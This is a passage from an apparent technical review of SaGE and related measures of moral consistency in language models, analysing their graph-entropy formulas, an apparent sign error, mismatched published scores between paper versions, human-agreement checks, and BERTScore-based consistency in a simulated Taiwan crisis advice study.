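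Ziems, Yu and colleagues (2022) applied the idea to chatbots in *The Moral Integrity Corpus*. They collected 38,000 pairs, each with a question and a chatbot's reply, and had three people independently write a rule for each pair. A rule had to contain a judgment and an action, be general, and make sense without the conversation. Bonagiri and colleagues took their questions from this collection, and their prompt for Vicuna repeats the definition almost word for word.

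Rules for the same reply can conflict. In one example, a chatbot was asked about smoking marijuana illegally and replied that it smoked to relax. The rules for this reply include "Breaking the law is wrong" and "It's okay to try recreational drugs." The reply breaks the first and follows the second, so Ziems and colleagues also had the annotators record whether each reply agreed with its rule.

Bonagiri and colleagues redefine a rule of thumb as a principle that a model has inferred from its training data and uses to judge right and wrong. But their pipeline cannot observe such a principle directly. Whichever model gave the answer, Vicuna writes the rule from the question and answer alone, so the rule is Vicuna's interpretation of the answer.

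### Why SaGE compares principles

Comparing rules rather than answers can remove differences that do not matter morally. Answers 1 and 3 in the running example both recommend telling the friend, but for different reasons, so a strict entailment test separates them. Vicuna might summarise both as "You should be honest with your friends", which would put their rules at distance 0. Bonagiri and colleagues report that scores based on rules agreed slightly better with human judgments than scores based on answers.

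Conflicting replies can also share a rule. Suppose one reply defends smoking marijuana illegally and another refuses to do it. Both could be given the rule "Breaking the law is wrong", because a reply may break the rule it is paired with. SaGE leaves out the label for whether a reply agrees with its rule, so it would then treat the two replies as perfectly consistent. The examples in its prompt may make this more likely, since they come from the collection of Ziems and colleagues, which includes rules that the reply breaks.

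The score also depends on how general the rules are. Forbes and colleagues asked for rules broad enough to cover several situations. Their example of too much detail was refusing to share macaroni cheese with a younger brother. In the running example, "You should be honest with your friends" fits answers 1, 3 and 5, while "You should tell a friend about an affair once you have proof" fits only answer 5. General rules would therefore make the same six answers look more consistent than specific ones would. The prompt calls for both generality and detail, so the balance between them depends on Vicuna.

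One worked example in the prompt does not follow the prompt's definition. The question is when a losing battle is worth fighting, the answer is never, and the rule is "Cowardice saves you from fights you cannot win." The rule states an advantage of cowardice but does not say what anyone should do. A language model that imitates the example could produce observations instead of moral principles.

Irrelevant rules are another source of error. When Ziems and colleagues trained language models to write rules, the best one produced an irrelevant rule nearly 28% of the time. Vicuna, which is newer, may do better. If it produced irrelevant rules independently and at the same rate, 81% of questions would have at least one among their five rules. Bonagiri and colleagues acknowledge that rule generation can be inconsistent, but expect the effect to be minor.

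### Two kinds of graph entropy

Graph entropy applies Shannon's formula to the points of a graph. Li and Wei (2015), in *A survey of recent results in (generalized) graph entropies*, divide the main measures into two classes. Classical measures sort the points into groups and use each group's share. Parametric measures give every point its own probability:

p(i) = f(i) / Σ f(j)

Here f can be any function of the points that is never negative and is not zero everywhere.

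Classical and parametric measures can give very different entropies for the same graph. In a star graph with one central point linked to four outer points, the outer points are interchangeable, so a classical measure puts them in one group and the centre in another. The groups contain 4/5 and 1/5 of the points, which gives an entropy of 0.50. A parametric measure might instead define f as a point's number of links, which is 4 for the centre and 1 for each outer point. The probabilities are then 1/2 for the centre and 1/8 for each outer point, which gives an entropy of 1.39.

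Semantic entropy resembles a classical measure, while SaGE is parametric. SaGE always produces five probabilities from five rules, even if some are identical.

### The workshop formula

Bonagiri, Vennam and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Moral Inconsistencies in Large Language Models*, an early workshop version of the work, define f(i) as the sum of the cosine distances from rule i to all the others:

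f(i) = Σ d(i, j)

A rule far from the rest gets a high probability. The entropy H of these probabilities is high when the rules contribute equally to the total distance, and lower when one rule accounts for much of it.

H alone cannot measure consistency, because it ignores how large the distances are. Five rules that are all 0.01 apart give the same maximum entropy as five rules that are all 1 apart. The workshop formula deals with this by multiplying H by D, the average distance over all pairs of rules:

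score = 1 − D × H

If all the rules are identical, D is 0 and the score should be 1. But H is undefined, because f is zero everywhere and the probabilities become 0 divided by 0. A program therefore has to set the product of D and H to 0 as a special case.

The score has no fixed minimum, because the maximum of H grows with the number of rules. If all the distances are 1, five rules score 1 − ln 5 = −0.61, and ten rules, the number of paraphrases in the workshop version, score −1.30. The number of rules affects the score even when opinion is divided in the same proportions. Suppose rules in opposite camps are 0.2 apart and rules in the same camp are identical. A 3-2 split then scores 0.81, while a 6-4 split scores 0.76.

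### The formula in the full paper

The full paper divides by log n, which removes most of this dependence on the number of rules. But it also replaces cosine distance with cosine similarity:

f(i) = Σ sim(i, j)

λ = Σ Σ sim(i, j) / (n(n − 1))

I = λ Σ p log p

SaGE = 1 − I / log n

The last two lines are equations 6 and 7 in the paper. The sum in equation 6 should have a minus sign in front of it, as in Shannon's formula. Without one, the result is always 1 or more when the similarities are not negative:

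- A probability lies between 0 and 1, so its logarithm is zero or negative, and so is Σ p log p.
- λ is positive, so I is also zero or negative.
- Subtracting I / log n from 1 therefore cannot lower the result below 1.

With the minus sign restored, however, greater similarity between the rules lowers the score. Bonagiri and colleagues say they multiply by λ, roughly the average similarity, so that the score reflects how similar the rules are, but equation 7 then subtracts the product from 1. The confusion probably arises because the paper defines the graph's links as distances and then computes f from similarities.

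The table compares three versions for five rules. The third version's score is 1 − D × H / log n, which combines the workshop formula's distances with the division by log n.

| Five rules | As printed | Minus sign restored | Distance, divided by log n |
|---|---|---|---|
| All identical | 2.25 | −0.25 | 1 |
| 3-2 split, similarity 0.8 between the groups | 2.13 | −0.13 | 0.88 |
| 3-2 split, similarity 0 between the groups | 1.64 | 0.36 | 0.41 |
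| All different, similarity 0 | 1.25 | 0.75 | 0 |

The printed version puts the cases in the right order but on the wrong scale. With the minus sign restored, identical rules get the lowest possible score and completely different ones the highest of the four. The values −0.25 and 2.25 differ from 0 and 2 because λ sums all 25 entries in the similarity table, including each rule's similarity to itself, but divides by 20. Only the distance version runs from 1 for identical rules to 0 for completely different ones, though it can fall slightly below 0 if some cosine similarities are negative.

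Li and Wei list a related measure in which the sum correctly appears without a minus sign:

λ (log n + Σ p log p)

This is the gap between the maximum entropy and the actual entropy, multiplied by a constant. Using it in equation 6 would not fix the score, because identical rules and completely different rules both give equal probabilities. The gap would be 0 in both cases, so both would score 1.

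### Which formula produced the published scores

The published scores fit neither reading of the full paper's equations. They are all below 1, with a maximum of 0.681, which rules out the printed version. The workshop version also reports a score for the paraphrased questions themselves, which should be very similar to one another. That score is 0.860, higher than for any model's answers, so scores must have risen with similarity, whereas under the formula with the restored minus sign they would have fallen.

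A distance formula fits both facts, but it is unclear whether the calculation included division by log n. Both papers report scores of 0.641 and 0.681 for the answers of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, but they disagree about which score belongs to which model. Only the full paper's formula divides by log n, which would change the scores for the same data, so at least one paper probably describes a different calculation from the one that produced its numbers.

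Bonagiri and colleagues published the same equations in the conference proceedings, and Bonagiri repeated them unchanged in the thesis a year later. The full paper names a public code repository, but it has not been established which formula the code computes. Comparing new results with the published ones would first require checking the code or reproducing a published score from the released answers.

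### Five rules in two groups

The distance version shows how little the entropy contributes. Suppose five rules fall into two groups, with a distance of 0 within each group and d between them. For a 3-2 split, the calculation is:

1. Six of the ten pairs contain one rule from each group, so D = 0.6d.
2. Each rule in the group of three is at distance d from two others, so f = 2d. Each rule in the group of two has f = 3d. The total is 12d.
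3. The probabilities are 1/6 for each of the three rules and 1/4 for each of the two.
4. H = 0.5 ln 6 + 0.5 ln 4 = 1.59, which is 0.99 of the maximum, ln 5.
5. The score is 1 − 0.6d × 0.99 = 1 − 0.59d.

For a 4-1 split, four of the ten pairs cross between the groups, so D = 0.4d. The distances form the star described above, with the dissenting rule at the centre, so that rule gets a probability of 1/2 and the others get 1/8 each. H is 1.39, or 0.86 of the maximum, and the score is 1 − 0.34d.

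The table adds other ways of dividing five rules, with the same distance d between any two different rules. The last column gives the discrete semantic entropy of the same groups.

| Groups | D | H / ln 5 | Score at d = 0.2 | Score at d = 1 | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | undefined | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 4-1 | 0.4d | 0.86 | 0.93 | 0.66 | 0.50 |
| 3-2 | 0.6d | 0.99 | 0.88 | 0.41 | 0.67 |
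| 3-1-1 | 0.7d | 0.96 | 0.87 | 0.33 | 0.95 |
| 1-1-1-1-1 | d | 1 | 0.80 | 0 | 1.61 |

The entropy factor is almost as high for two opposing camps as for five unrelated rules, so it does not indicate how many positions there are. Its lowest possible value for five vectors compared by cosine distance is 0.86, so the average distance, D, determines most of the score. Since 1 − D is the average cosine similarity, SaGE exceeds that average by at most 0.14 × D. In the 4-1 case with d = 0.2, the average similarity is 0.92 and SaGE is 0.93. For the 3-2 split, both round to 0.88. D is the uncertainty score that Grewal and colleagues proposed, so for five rules SaGE is nearly the same as 1 minus their score.

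Across the full paper's 11 models, the SaGE scores for rules likewise correlate closely (0.99) with average BERTScore, which also averages a similarity over pairs.

SaGE therefore has the main weakness of embeddings, which often place opposite verdicts close together. Suppose three rules are in favor of telling a friend about an affair and two are against it, and the distance between the two groups is 0.2. SaGE is then 0.88, which suggests fairly consistent answers. Semantic entropy over the two verdicts is 0.67, near its maximum of 0.69 for two groups.

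The opposite error can occur when Vicuna writes an irrelevant rule. If a model gives the same advice five times and Vicuna summarises four of the answers identically, one stray rule at a distance of 0.8 lowers the score from 1 to 0.72. A researcher could estimate this effect by giving Vicuna the same answer five times and computing SaGE on the resulting rules. Any score below 1 would come from Vicuna.

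A SaGE score also doesn't measure how often a model answers consistently. Bonagiri interprets the maximum score of 0.681 as evidence that even the most advanced models fail to reason consistently "more than 30% of the time". Under the distance version, five rules score 0.68 if every pair is 0.32 apart, which could happen if they express one principle in different words. A 3-2 split between opposite principles also scores 0.68 if the two groups are 0.54 apart. Readers therefore can't tell from the score how many conflicts there are or how serious they are.

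### The two models from the running example

The formula also works on answers directly, and Bonagiri and colleagues report scores for both answers and rules. Applying it to the invented similarities used earlier to test different cutoffs can therefore show how SaGE would rank model A, which mostly recommends telling the friend, and model B, which is evenly split.

| Model | Average similarity | H / ln 6 | SaGE, distance version |
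|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.69 | 0.99 | 0.70 |
| B | 0.65 | 1 | 0.65 |

SaGE ranks model A as only slightly more consistent than model B, and this ranking depends on the assumed similarity of 0.45 between model B's opposite verdicts. If the embedding model rated their similarity above 0.53, model B would rank higher. At 0.8, model B would score 0.86. Even without a cutoff, the result therefore still depends on the similarity the embedding model assigns to opposite verdicts.

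### A graph entropy that forms clusters

A graph-based score can also take account of logical relations. Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Semantic Equivalence*, start with the clusters of semantic entropy and use an NLI classifier to find which clusters imply or contradict others. Their calculation has three parts:

1. Keep only the most specific clusters, meaning those that no other cluster implies. Add to each one the shares of all the more general clusters it implies.
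2. Rescale these totals to sum to one and compute their entropy.
3. Multiply the entropy by 1 plus the proportion of pairs among the remaining clusters that contradict each other.

Suppose three answers are "tell your friend" and two are "do not tell your friend". Neither implies the other, so they form two clusters and the entropy is 0.67. The two clusters contradict each other, so the score doubles to 1.35. Under SaGE, the same split counts as only mildly inconsistent whenever the embeddings are close together.

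The method has difficulty with conditions. If three answers are "tell your friend" and two are "tell your friend if you are certain", the first cluster implies the second, so only "tell your friend" remains and the score is 0. The method thus treats the conditional answer as a less specific version of the same advice.

Dong and colleagues tested the method on factual questions, where a vague answer such as "in the early 20th century" is compatible with a more precise one such as "in the 1920s". On questions whose answers were logically related in this way, the method improved the AUROC for detecting wrong answers by up to 7.1% over semantic entropy. It depends on the classifier's labels being coherent. In their checks, implication was transitive 97.0% of the time, and contradiction held in both directions 92.8% of the time.

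## What the SaGE experiments found

Bonagiri and colleagues computed SaGE scores for 11 language models released in 2022 and 2023. Scores for the models' answers ranged from 0.243 for OPT-125m to 0.681 for GPT-3.5 Turbo, and the researchers concluded that even the best models of the time were morally inconsistent. But it is unclear how much inconsistency a score of 0.681 represents, and the two published versions of the results attribute that score to different models.

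### The Moral Consistency Corpus

Bonagiri and colleagues drew 10,000 questions at random from the Moral Integrity Corpus of Ziems and colleagues and had Vicuna paraphrase each one five times. They filtered the paraphrases with ParaScore, an automatic measure that gives higher scores to paraphrases with a similar meaning but different wording. They released the resulting 50,000 questions, with the models' answers and the rules of thumb, as the Moral Consistency Corpus, or *MCC* (2024). They warn that nobody fully monitored the generated text.

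Some questions in the original collection, such as when it is worth fighting a losing battle, do not call for a verdict. A model could mention a sick child in one answer and a political cause in another without contradicting itself, but SaGE would count the difference as inconsistency. For a later check by human raters, the researchers selected 500 questions that demand a moral opinion, which suggests that not all the others do.

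The 11 models were five sizes of OPT, two sizes of Llama 2, Falcon 7B, Mistral 7B, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4. Because access to the two GPT models was limited, their scores cover only 10% of the corpus. Some questions produce more varied answers than others, so these scores are not strictly comparable with those of the other models.

### Scores on answers and on rules

The full paper gives each model's SaGE score on its answers and on the rules of thumb:

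| Model | Answers | Rules | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-125m | 0.243 | 0.252 | +0.009 |
| OPT-1.3b | 0.263 | 0.268 | +0.005 |
| OPT-2.7b | 0.277 | 0.284 | +0.007 |
| OPT-6.7b | 0.282 | 0.290 | +0.008 |
| OPT-13b | 0.312 | 0.318 | +0.006 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.405 | 0.407 | +0.002 |
| Llama-2-7b | 0.362 | 0.452 | +0.090 |
| Falcon-7b | 0.584 | 0.563 | −0.021 |
| Llama-2-13b | 0.595 | 0.575 | −0.020 |
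| GPT-4 | 0.641 | 0.438 | −0.203 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.681 | 0.478 | −0.203 |

Bonagiri and colleagues define moral consistency as following equivalent rules in similar situations, yet their headline score of 0.681 is for answers. The highest score for rules is 0.575, and in their conference slides they also give around 0.575 as the consistency of the best models. GPT-4 ranks second on answers but fifth on rules, behind Llama-2-7b.

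If the extraction step removed only irrelevant differences between answers, the scores should rise. Seven models' scores do rise, but only Llama-2-7b's rises by 0.01 or more. The large fall in the GPT models' scores has at least two possible explanations. Their answers may share content unrelated to any moral principle, such as a reminder that the speaker is an AI, which would inflate the score on answers. Or Vicuna may write different rules for answers that agree, which would lower the score on rules. The published results are not enough to tell these explanations apart, so it is unclear which column is more accurate.

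The similarity measure also affects the comparison between models. GPT-4 and Llama-2-7b have almost the same average BERTScore on answers, 0.568 and 0.564, but their SaGE scores are 0.641 and 0.362. Llama-2-7b also has the highest ROUGE score of any model, meaning its answers share the most wording, but its SaGE score is lower than Mistral-7B's.

In the later thesis, Bonagiri concludes that moral consistency does not improve predictably with a model's size. The three models with about 7 billion parameters outside the OPT family support this, since their scores on answers range from 0.362 to 0.584. Within the OPT family, however, the score rises with every increase in size, and the larger Llama 2 model scores higher than the smaller one. Bonagiri emphasises as a counterexample that GPT-4 scores lower than GPT-3.5 Turbo, but GPT-4 scores higher in the workshop version.

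Another difference is that the OPT models were trained only to predict text, while the other six were also trained to follow instructions or hold conversations. An OPT model may drift away from the question, so its low score does not necessarily mean that it takes conflicting moral positions.

### What a score of 0.681 means

SaGE gives a score of 1 only if all the texts have the same embedding, and different wordings of one idea rarely do. The paraphrased questions, which Bonagiri and colleagues had filtered for similar meaning, scored 0.860 in the workshop version. A model that gave the same advice every time in different words might therefore score well below 1. Taking 0.860 as the practical ceiling, the best model falls short by 0.18, compared with 0.32 if the ceiling is 1.

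The ceiling for answers may be lower still. The paraphrased questions scored 0.40 on ROUGE, compared with 0.15 to 0.25 for the answers of the five models in that version. Answers can also differ in their examples and level of detail while giving the same advice. A researcher could estimate the ceiling by writing five rewordings of one answer that all give the same advice, then computing SaGE on them.

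The value of 0.860 may not apply directly to the full paper's scores, because the workshop formula does not divide by log n. If the researchers used that formula with ten paraphrases, dividing by log n would raise the score for the questions to 0.94.

Interpreting a score also requires knowing the score for texts that have little in common. Kilov, Yanik Guyot and colleagues (2026) measured this baseline for a related test in *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*. They asked eight models to list the morally relevant features of 1,000 short cases, first in a clean version and then with distractions such as an emotional story or an unrelated chat history. The average embedding similarity between the two lists was 0.80 to 0.86, depending on the model. For 500 pairs of unrelated cases, the average similarity between a model's lists was still 0.57 to 0.69.

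With both a floor and a ceiling, a researcher can rescale the score:

rescaled score = (score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

For Nemotron 3 Super, one of the eight models, the floor was 0.63 and the similarity with distractions was about 0.80. With a ceiling of 1, the rescaled score is 0.46, so a similarity of 0.80 is less than halfway from unrelated lists to identical ones. A lower, more realistic ceiling would raise the score.

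Kilov and colleagues used a different embedding model, so their floors do not apply to SaGE. OPT-125m's score of 0.243 suggests that SaGE's floor is much lower. If the floor is 0.20 and the ceiling is 0.86, rescaling the scores to run from 0 at the floor to 1 at the ceiling changes the maximum on answers from 0.681 to 0.73 and the maximum on rules from 0.575 to 0.57.

Measuring a separate floor for each model would also help identify empty answers. Kilov and colleagues warn that a model that gives generic answers would look perfectly stable in their test. For example, a model that answers every moral question with "it depends on your values" would get a SaGE score of 1. Its answers to unrelated questions would be just as similar, so its floor would also be 1, and we could learn nothing about its moral views from the score.

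### The human check

Bonagiri and colleagues compared SaGE with human judgments on the 500 questions they had picked out. Three raters looked at pairs of answers and labelled each pair as equivalent in meaning, not equivalent, or uncertain. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement that is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at chance level, was 0.868. The researchers then calculated how closely each automatic score followed the human labels:

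| Score | Correlation using answers | Correlation using rules | Gain from rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.391 | 0.412 | 0.021 |
| ROUGE | 0.459 | 0.476 | 0.017 |
| BERTScore | 0.522 | 0.527 | 0.005 |
| SaGE | 0.561 | 0.592 | 0.031 |

SaGE correlated most strongly with the human judgments, but only moderately. Its correlation of 0.592 accounts for about 35% of the variation in those judgments, compared with 28% for BERTScore on rules.

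The advantage of rules over answers is also uncertain. The correlation for rules is 0.592, and with 500 questions its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.53 to 0.65, which includes the 0.561 for answers. A paired test would be more precise because both correlations use the same questions. Bonagiri and colleagues call the increase significant but don't report a test.

The raters judged whether two answers had the same meaning, which is stricter than judging whether they had the same verdict. Two answers that both recommend telling a friend about an affair could count as not equivalent if they give different reasons. The correlations therefore support SaGE as a measure of similar meaning, but they do not show how well it detects opposite moral advice.

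The paper also gives two accounts of how the researchers turned the labels into a human consistency score. In the main text, they assign 1 to "equivalent" and 0 to "not equivalent", then take the entropy of these labels for each question. This would be a poor measure of consistency, because the entropy is 0 both when every pair matches and when no pair does. The table shows the result for five answers, which form ten pairs:

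| Groups of equivalent answers | Matching pairs | Average label | Entropy of the labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 1 | 0 |
| 4-1 | 6 | 0.6 | 0.67 |
| 3-2 | 4 | 0.4 | 0.67 |
| 3-1-1 | 3 | 0.3 | 0.61 |
| 1-1-1-1-1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The entropy is the same for five equivalent answers as for five different ones, so no good measure of consistency could correlate strongly with it. The average label distinguishes the two cases. The caption of the paper's correlation table and the conference slides of Bonagiri and colleagues both refer to the average of the human annotations, so the published correlations probably use the average, although the main text describes the entropy.

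### Differences between the workshop version and the full paper

Several results changed between the two versions:

| Result | Workshop version | Full paper |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, answers | 0.641 | 0.681 |
| GPT-4, answers | 0.681 | 0.641 |
| GPT-3.5, rules | 0.478 | 0.478 |
| GPT-4, rules | 0.533 | 0.438 |
| Falcon-7b, answers | 0.559 | 0.584 |
| Llama-2-13b, answers | 0.538 | 0.595 |
| SaGE and human labels, answers | 0.561 | 0.561 |
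| SaGE and human labels, rules | 0.696 | 0.592 |

Between the two versions of the paper, the two GPT models swap SaGE scores on answers, and they swap BLEU, ROUGE and BERTScore results on both answers and rules. They do not swap SaGE scores on rules, where GPT-3.5 scores 0.478 in both versions while GPT-4 falls from 0.533 in the workshop version to 0.438 in the other. GPT-4 is the most consistent model in the workshop version on both answers and rules, so it is unclear from the published results whether it was more or less consistent than GPT-3.5.

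The workshop version and the full paper also rank Falcon-7b and Llama-2-13b in opposite orders. In the workshop version, Falcon-7b scores higher, which Bonagiri and colleagues describe as surprising because it is the smaller model and ranked lower on existing tests. In the full paper, Llama-2-13b scores higher on both answers and rules.

Some changes are expected, because the workshop version used a different formula and ten paraphrases per question instead of five. The exact matches between the GPT models' scores are harder to explain.

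The workshop version and the full paper report identical correlations with human labels for answers, on all four automatic scores, even though they describe the labeling differently. The workshop version describes 1,000 randomly selected questions and a Fleiss' kappa, another measure of agreement between raters, of 0.68. The full paper describes 500 hand-picked questions and an alpha of 0.868. The correlations for rules are all lower in the full paper, with BLEU's falling the most, from 0.619 to 0.412. The evidence for using rules is therefore much weaker in the full paper, where they raised SaGE's correlation with the human labels by 0.031, compared with 0.135 in the workshop version.

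### Temperature, accuracy and rule prompting

Bonagiri and colleagues found that raising the temperature from 0 to 1.5 made answers to an identical question less consistent but had almost no effect on the consistency of answers to paraphrases. They also found no significant correlation between SaGE and accuracy on two benchmarks with answer keys, TruthfulQA and HellaSwag. The correlations calculated from their published figures are 0.28 for TruthfulQA and 0.62 for HellaSwag. Because they tested only nine models, the lack of a significant correlation is weak evidence that SaGE and accuracy are unrelated.

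In a further experiment, they tried to make GPT-3.5 more consistent by adding a rule of thumb to the prompt. The rules came from the human annotators of the Moral Integrity Corpus, and the prompt told the model to keep the rule in mind while answering. On 500 hand-picked questions, the SaGE score rose from 0.438 to 0.548. The starting value does not match GPT-3.5's score in the main results:

| Source of the scores | BLEU | ROUGE | BERTScore | SaGE |
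|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main results, GPT-3.5 rules | 0.015 | 0.151 | 0.529 | 0.478 |
| Main results, GPT-4 rules | 0.017 | 0.166 | 0.486 | 0.438 |
| Prompting experiment, GPT-3.5 before | 0.015 | 0.151 | 0.529 | 0.438 |
| Prompting experiment, GPT-3.5 after | 0.018 | 0.169 | 0.565 | 0.548 |

The first three starting values match GPT-3.5's main results, but the SaGE value matches GPT-4's. The GPT-3.5 matches are also unexpected, because its main results cover 10% of the corpus rather than the 500 hand-picked questions. If the correct starting SaGE value is 0.478, the improvement is 0.07 instead of 0.11.

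Both versions of the improvement are hard to interpret. A model that has just read a rule may repeat its wording, and Vicuna may then copy that wording into the rule it extracts. This would raise the score even if the model's advice varied as much as before. But if GPT-3.5 received the same rule with all five paraphrases and followed it each time, the score should have been much closer to the 0.860 for paraphrased questions. Either the model often ignored the rule, or SaGE gives a low score to answers that apply one rule in different words. Comparing the verdicts before and after the rule was added would help show which.

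The thesis presents the result as evidence that language models have an underlying capacity for coherent moral reasoning. The full paper more cautiously describes the method as naive and ineffective for building morally aligned models. The experiment shows at most that GPT-3.5 can follow an instruction, and a harmful rule might have raised the score just as much.

### Later uses and criticism

The scores in the 2025 thesis are the same as those in the full paper, with no newer models. The project page of Precog, Bonagiri's research group in Hyderabad, lists only the 2024 paper. The published scores are therefore a poor guide to current models, five of which gave the same verdict on at least 9 of 10 paraphrase pairs in *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*

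Other researchers have cited SaGE's conclusion more often than they have used its score. *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), a review of psychological tests for language models, cites SaGE's finding of low moral consistency in arguing that good results on moral tests do not imply stable moral beliefs. *Consistency in Language Models* (2025), a survey of the wider field, lists the SaGE paper in its references.

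Newer experiments on consistency have used other measures. Nokhiz and colleagues look for logical contradictions, and Kilov and colleagues compare embeddings directly, without rules of thumb or entropy. *Improving Consistency in Large Language Models through Chain of Guidance* (2025) uses three scores to test a prompting method, based on entailment, paraphrase detection and shared wording. The method raised GPT-3.5's entailment score from 41.5 to 86.8, but its shared-wording score only from 49.9 to 64.7. The measured benefit of a prompting method can depend heavily on the score, so this is another reason to be cautious about the SaGE experiment with rules of thumb.

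The position paper *Why LLMs Should Be Reasonably Morally Inconsistent* (2026) makes a broader criticism, directed at the goal of consistency itself. It distinguishes six kinds of moral consistency, argues that inconsistency can be justified and desirable in each, and calls recent benchmarks misguided for treating consistency as an unqualified good. It proposes that models should normally be consistent but may depart from this when they have a recognisable moral or contextual reason and make that reason clear.

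This argument is weaker against a test based on paraphrases than against one that compares different situations, because rewording a question should not introduce a new moral reason. It still applies to SaGE when a paraphrase changes the question slightly, or when a model discusses different sides of a hard dilemma in different answers. SaGE lowers the score in these cases even if the model explains why its answers differ.

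## Long answers that are neither equivalent nor contradictory

Shrivastava and colleagues tried two-way entailment in early tests of the consistency of military advice. In their simulated crisis, Chinese vessels harass American warships near Taiwan, and a language model advises the US president in one paragraph. Two-way entailment put nearly every answer in its own cluster, so measured inconsistency was too high throughout to show any differences between models or between versions of the crisis.

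Shrivastava and colleagues attribute this to the fact that a response of several sentences almost always contains a mix of information that no other response has, so two responses rarely entail each other. They then tried the relaxed rule, which requires entailment in only one direction and no contradiction. The scores stayed just as high because most pairs were neutral in both directions.

### A score that counts pairs

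To turn the clusters into a number, Shrivastava and colleagues used this formula instead of entropy:

score = Σ (n − |Cᵢ|) / (n² − n)

Here n is the number of answers and |Cᵢ| is the size of the cluster that contains answer i, so n − |Cᵢ| is the number of answers outside that cluster. For a 3-2 split, three answers each have two outside their cluster, and two answers each have three:

(3 × 2 + 2 × 3) / (25 − 5) = 12 / 20 = 0.6

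The sum counts every pair from different clusters twice, and n² − n counts every possible pair twice. The score is therefore the share of pairs in different clusters, here 6 of 10. It runs from 0 to 1 for any number of answers. It also equals D, the average distance in the SaGE formula, if matching answers are at distance 0 and all others at distance 1.

The pair score changes little when most clusters are small. If 20 answers form ten clusters of two, the pair score is 0.95, while the normalised entropy is 0.77. The pair score may therefore have hidden some differences between models, but entropy would not have solved the problem. *Beyond Semantic Entropy* (2025) reports that longer answers form more clusters, which pushes discrete entropy towards its maximum as well.

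### How a stable adviser can look inconsistent

A model can get the worst possible score even if its answers never contradict each other. Suppose it has a fixed list of ten compatible measures for the crisis, such as opening a hotline and consulting allies, and mentions four of them at random each time. There are 210 possible sets of four. Twenty answers form 190 pairs, so on average about one pair will list the same four measures, and the pair score will be above 0.99. The relaxed rule gives the same result, because one list of four can't imply a different list of four.

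The prompt in the crisis study encourages this kind of variation because it asks for "one to a few recommended courses of action". Moral questions often do too. If someone asks whether to tell a friend about an affair, one answer may discuss the friend's rights and another may discuss choosing a private moment.

Neutral pairs are also common in other open-ended tests. In *RECOM* (2026), five models answered questions from the Reddit forum AskReddit in under 50 words, and an NLI classifier compared sentences from their answers with people's replies. Depending on the model, the classifier labelled 60% to 76% of the pairs neutral and 1.9% to 3.6% entailment. Entailment should be more common between two answers from one model than between a model's answer and a person's reply, but the figures show that one open-ended reply rarely implies another.

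A better comparison rule can help when the question has a single factual answer. Hoche and colleagues trained a rule that gave their pairs of short and long correct answers an average similarity of 0.80, compared with 0.29 from the NLI classifier. But a paragraph of advice has no single fact for such a rule to compare.

### One minus BERTScore

Shrivastava and colleagues switched to BERTScore, which gives a degree of similarity instead of a yes-or-no match. It works in four steps:

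1. A language model turns each token of both texts into a vector that depends on the surrounding words.
2. The program matches each token in one text with the most similar token in the other and averages the cosine similarities.
3. It repeats this in the other direction and combines the two averages, P and R, into F1 = 2PR / (P + R).
4. It rescales the result so that most scores fall between 0 and 1.

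The inconsistency of two answers is 1 minus this value. Shrivastava and colleagues drew 20 answers at a temperature of 1 and averaged the inconsistency over all 190 pairs. They did this 20 times for each of five models: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini.

To find out what the numbers mean, they had GPT-4o mini answer the questions in TruthfulQA at four different lengths and then alter its own answers. They compared each altered text with the original:

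| Alteration | Average inconsistency |
|---|---|
| Replace at least two words per sentence with synonyms | 0.08 |
| Reorder clauses or sentences | 0.17 |
| Change what the text says but keep its structure | 0.37 |

A value of 0.25 or more was taken as a sign of at least some difference in meaning. In a fourth alteration, GPT-4o mini added an irrelevant sentence, such as one about bananas and potassium. The added sentence had less effect in longer texts because it made up a smaller part of them.

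### A reversed verdict or a changed topic

The test shows that BERTScore is more sensitive to new content than to synonyms or reordering. It does not show whether BERTScore detects a reversed verdict, because the instruction for the third alteration was to change entirely what the text says. Shrivastava and colleagues print five random examples. In one, Americans work fewer hours instead of more, a clear reversal. Two others change the subject, for instance from peanut butter and George Washington Carver to chocolate and Milton Hershey. The remaining two keep the subject but make different claims about it. The average of 0.37 combines all these kinds of change.

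A reversal can be much smaller than any of them. For example, if every word shared by "You should tell your friend" and "You should not tell your friend" has a similarity of 1 to its counterpart, and "not" has a similarity of 0.5 to its closest match, the two averages are 1 and 0.92, F1 is 0.96, and the inconsistency is 0.04 before rescaling. In practice, "not" also changes the vectors of the surrounding words, and rescaling stretches the differences, so the real value would probably be higher. But in a paragraph of 100 words, one "not" would count for even less, just as the irrelevant sentence did in longer texts. A direct test would add a fourth row to the table, for texts in which only the verdict changes.

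The pairs of answers that Shrivastava and colleagues publish with their scores show a related problem. The table summarises four of them.

| Inconsistency | First answer | Second answer | Compatible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | Express regret, propose talks, keep forces in place | The same steps, with orders not to engage unless directly threatened | Yes |
| 0.39 | Open direct communication and seek a diplomatic solution | Request a ceasefire and negotiations | Yes |
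| 0.72 | Send more ships to ensure overwhelming force | Move the task force away from the conflict zone | Hardly |
| 0.73 | Start talks through the UN, withdraw the damaged destroyer, continue military aid | Ask for a UN Security Council session, set up a hotline, speed up automated defences | Yes |

The last two pairs have almost the same score, but only one contains conflicting advice. A president could follow all the advice in the other. The second pair scores above the 0.37 average for texts with a changed meaning, although both answers recommend much the same thing. A high score therefore means that two answers differ in content, and a person must read them to find out whether they conflict.

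Another reason for caution is that both BERTScore and DeBERTa performed poorly in *SeSE* (2025) at judging whether a long response supports a short claim. This differs from comparing two responses, but testing moral consistency also requires judging whether a long answer supports a particular verdict.

### What the crisis study found

All five models' inconsistency scores indicated differences in meaning. GPT-4 was the least consistent, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o mini were the most consistent. Scores fell when the prompt continued the story with an incident in which an American destroyer fires on militia vessels and kills people. Shrivastava and colleagues suggest that the incident left fewer reasonable decisions to choose from. If so, the score partly measures how many sensible options there are, as in the example of the adviser with ten measures.

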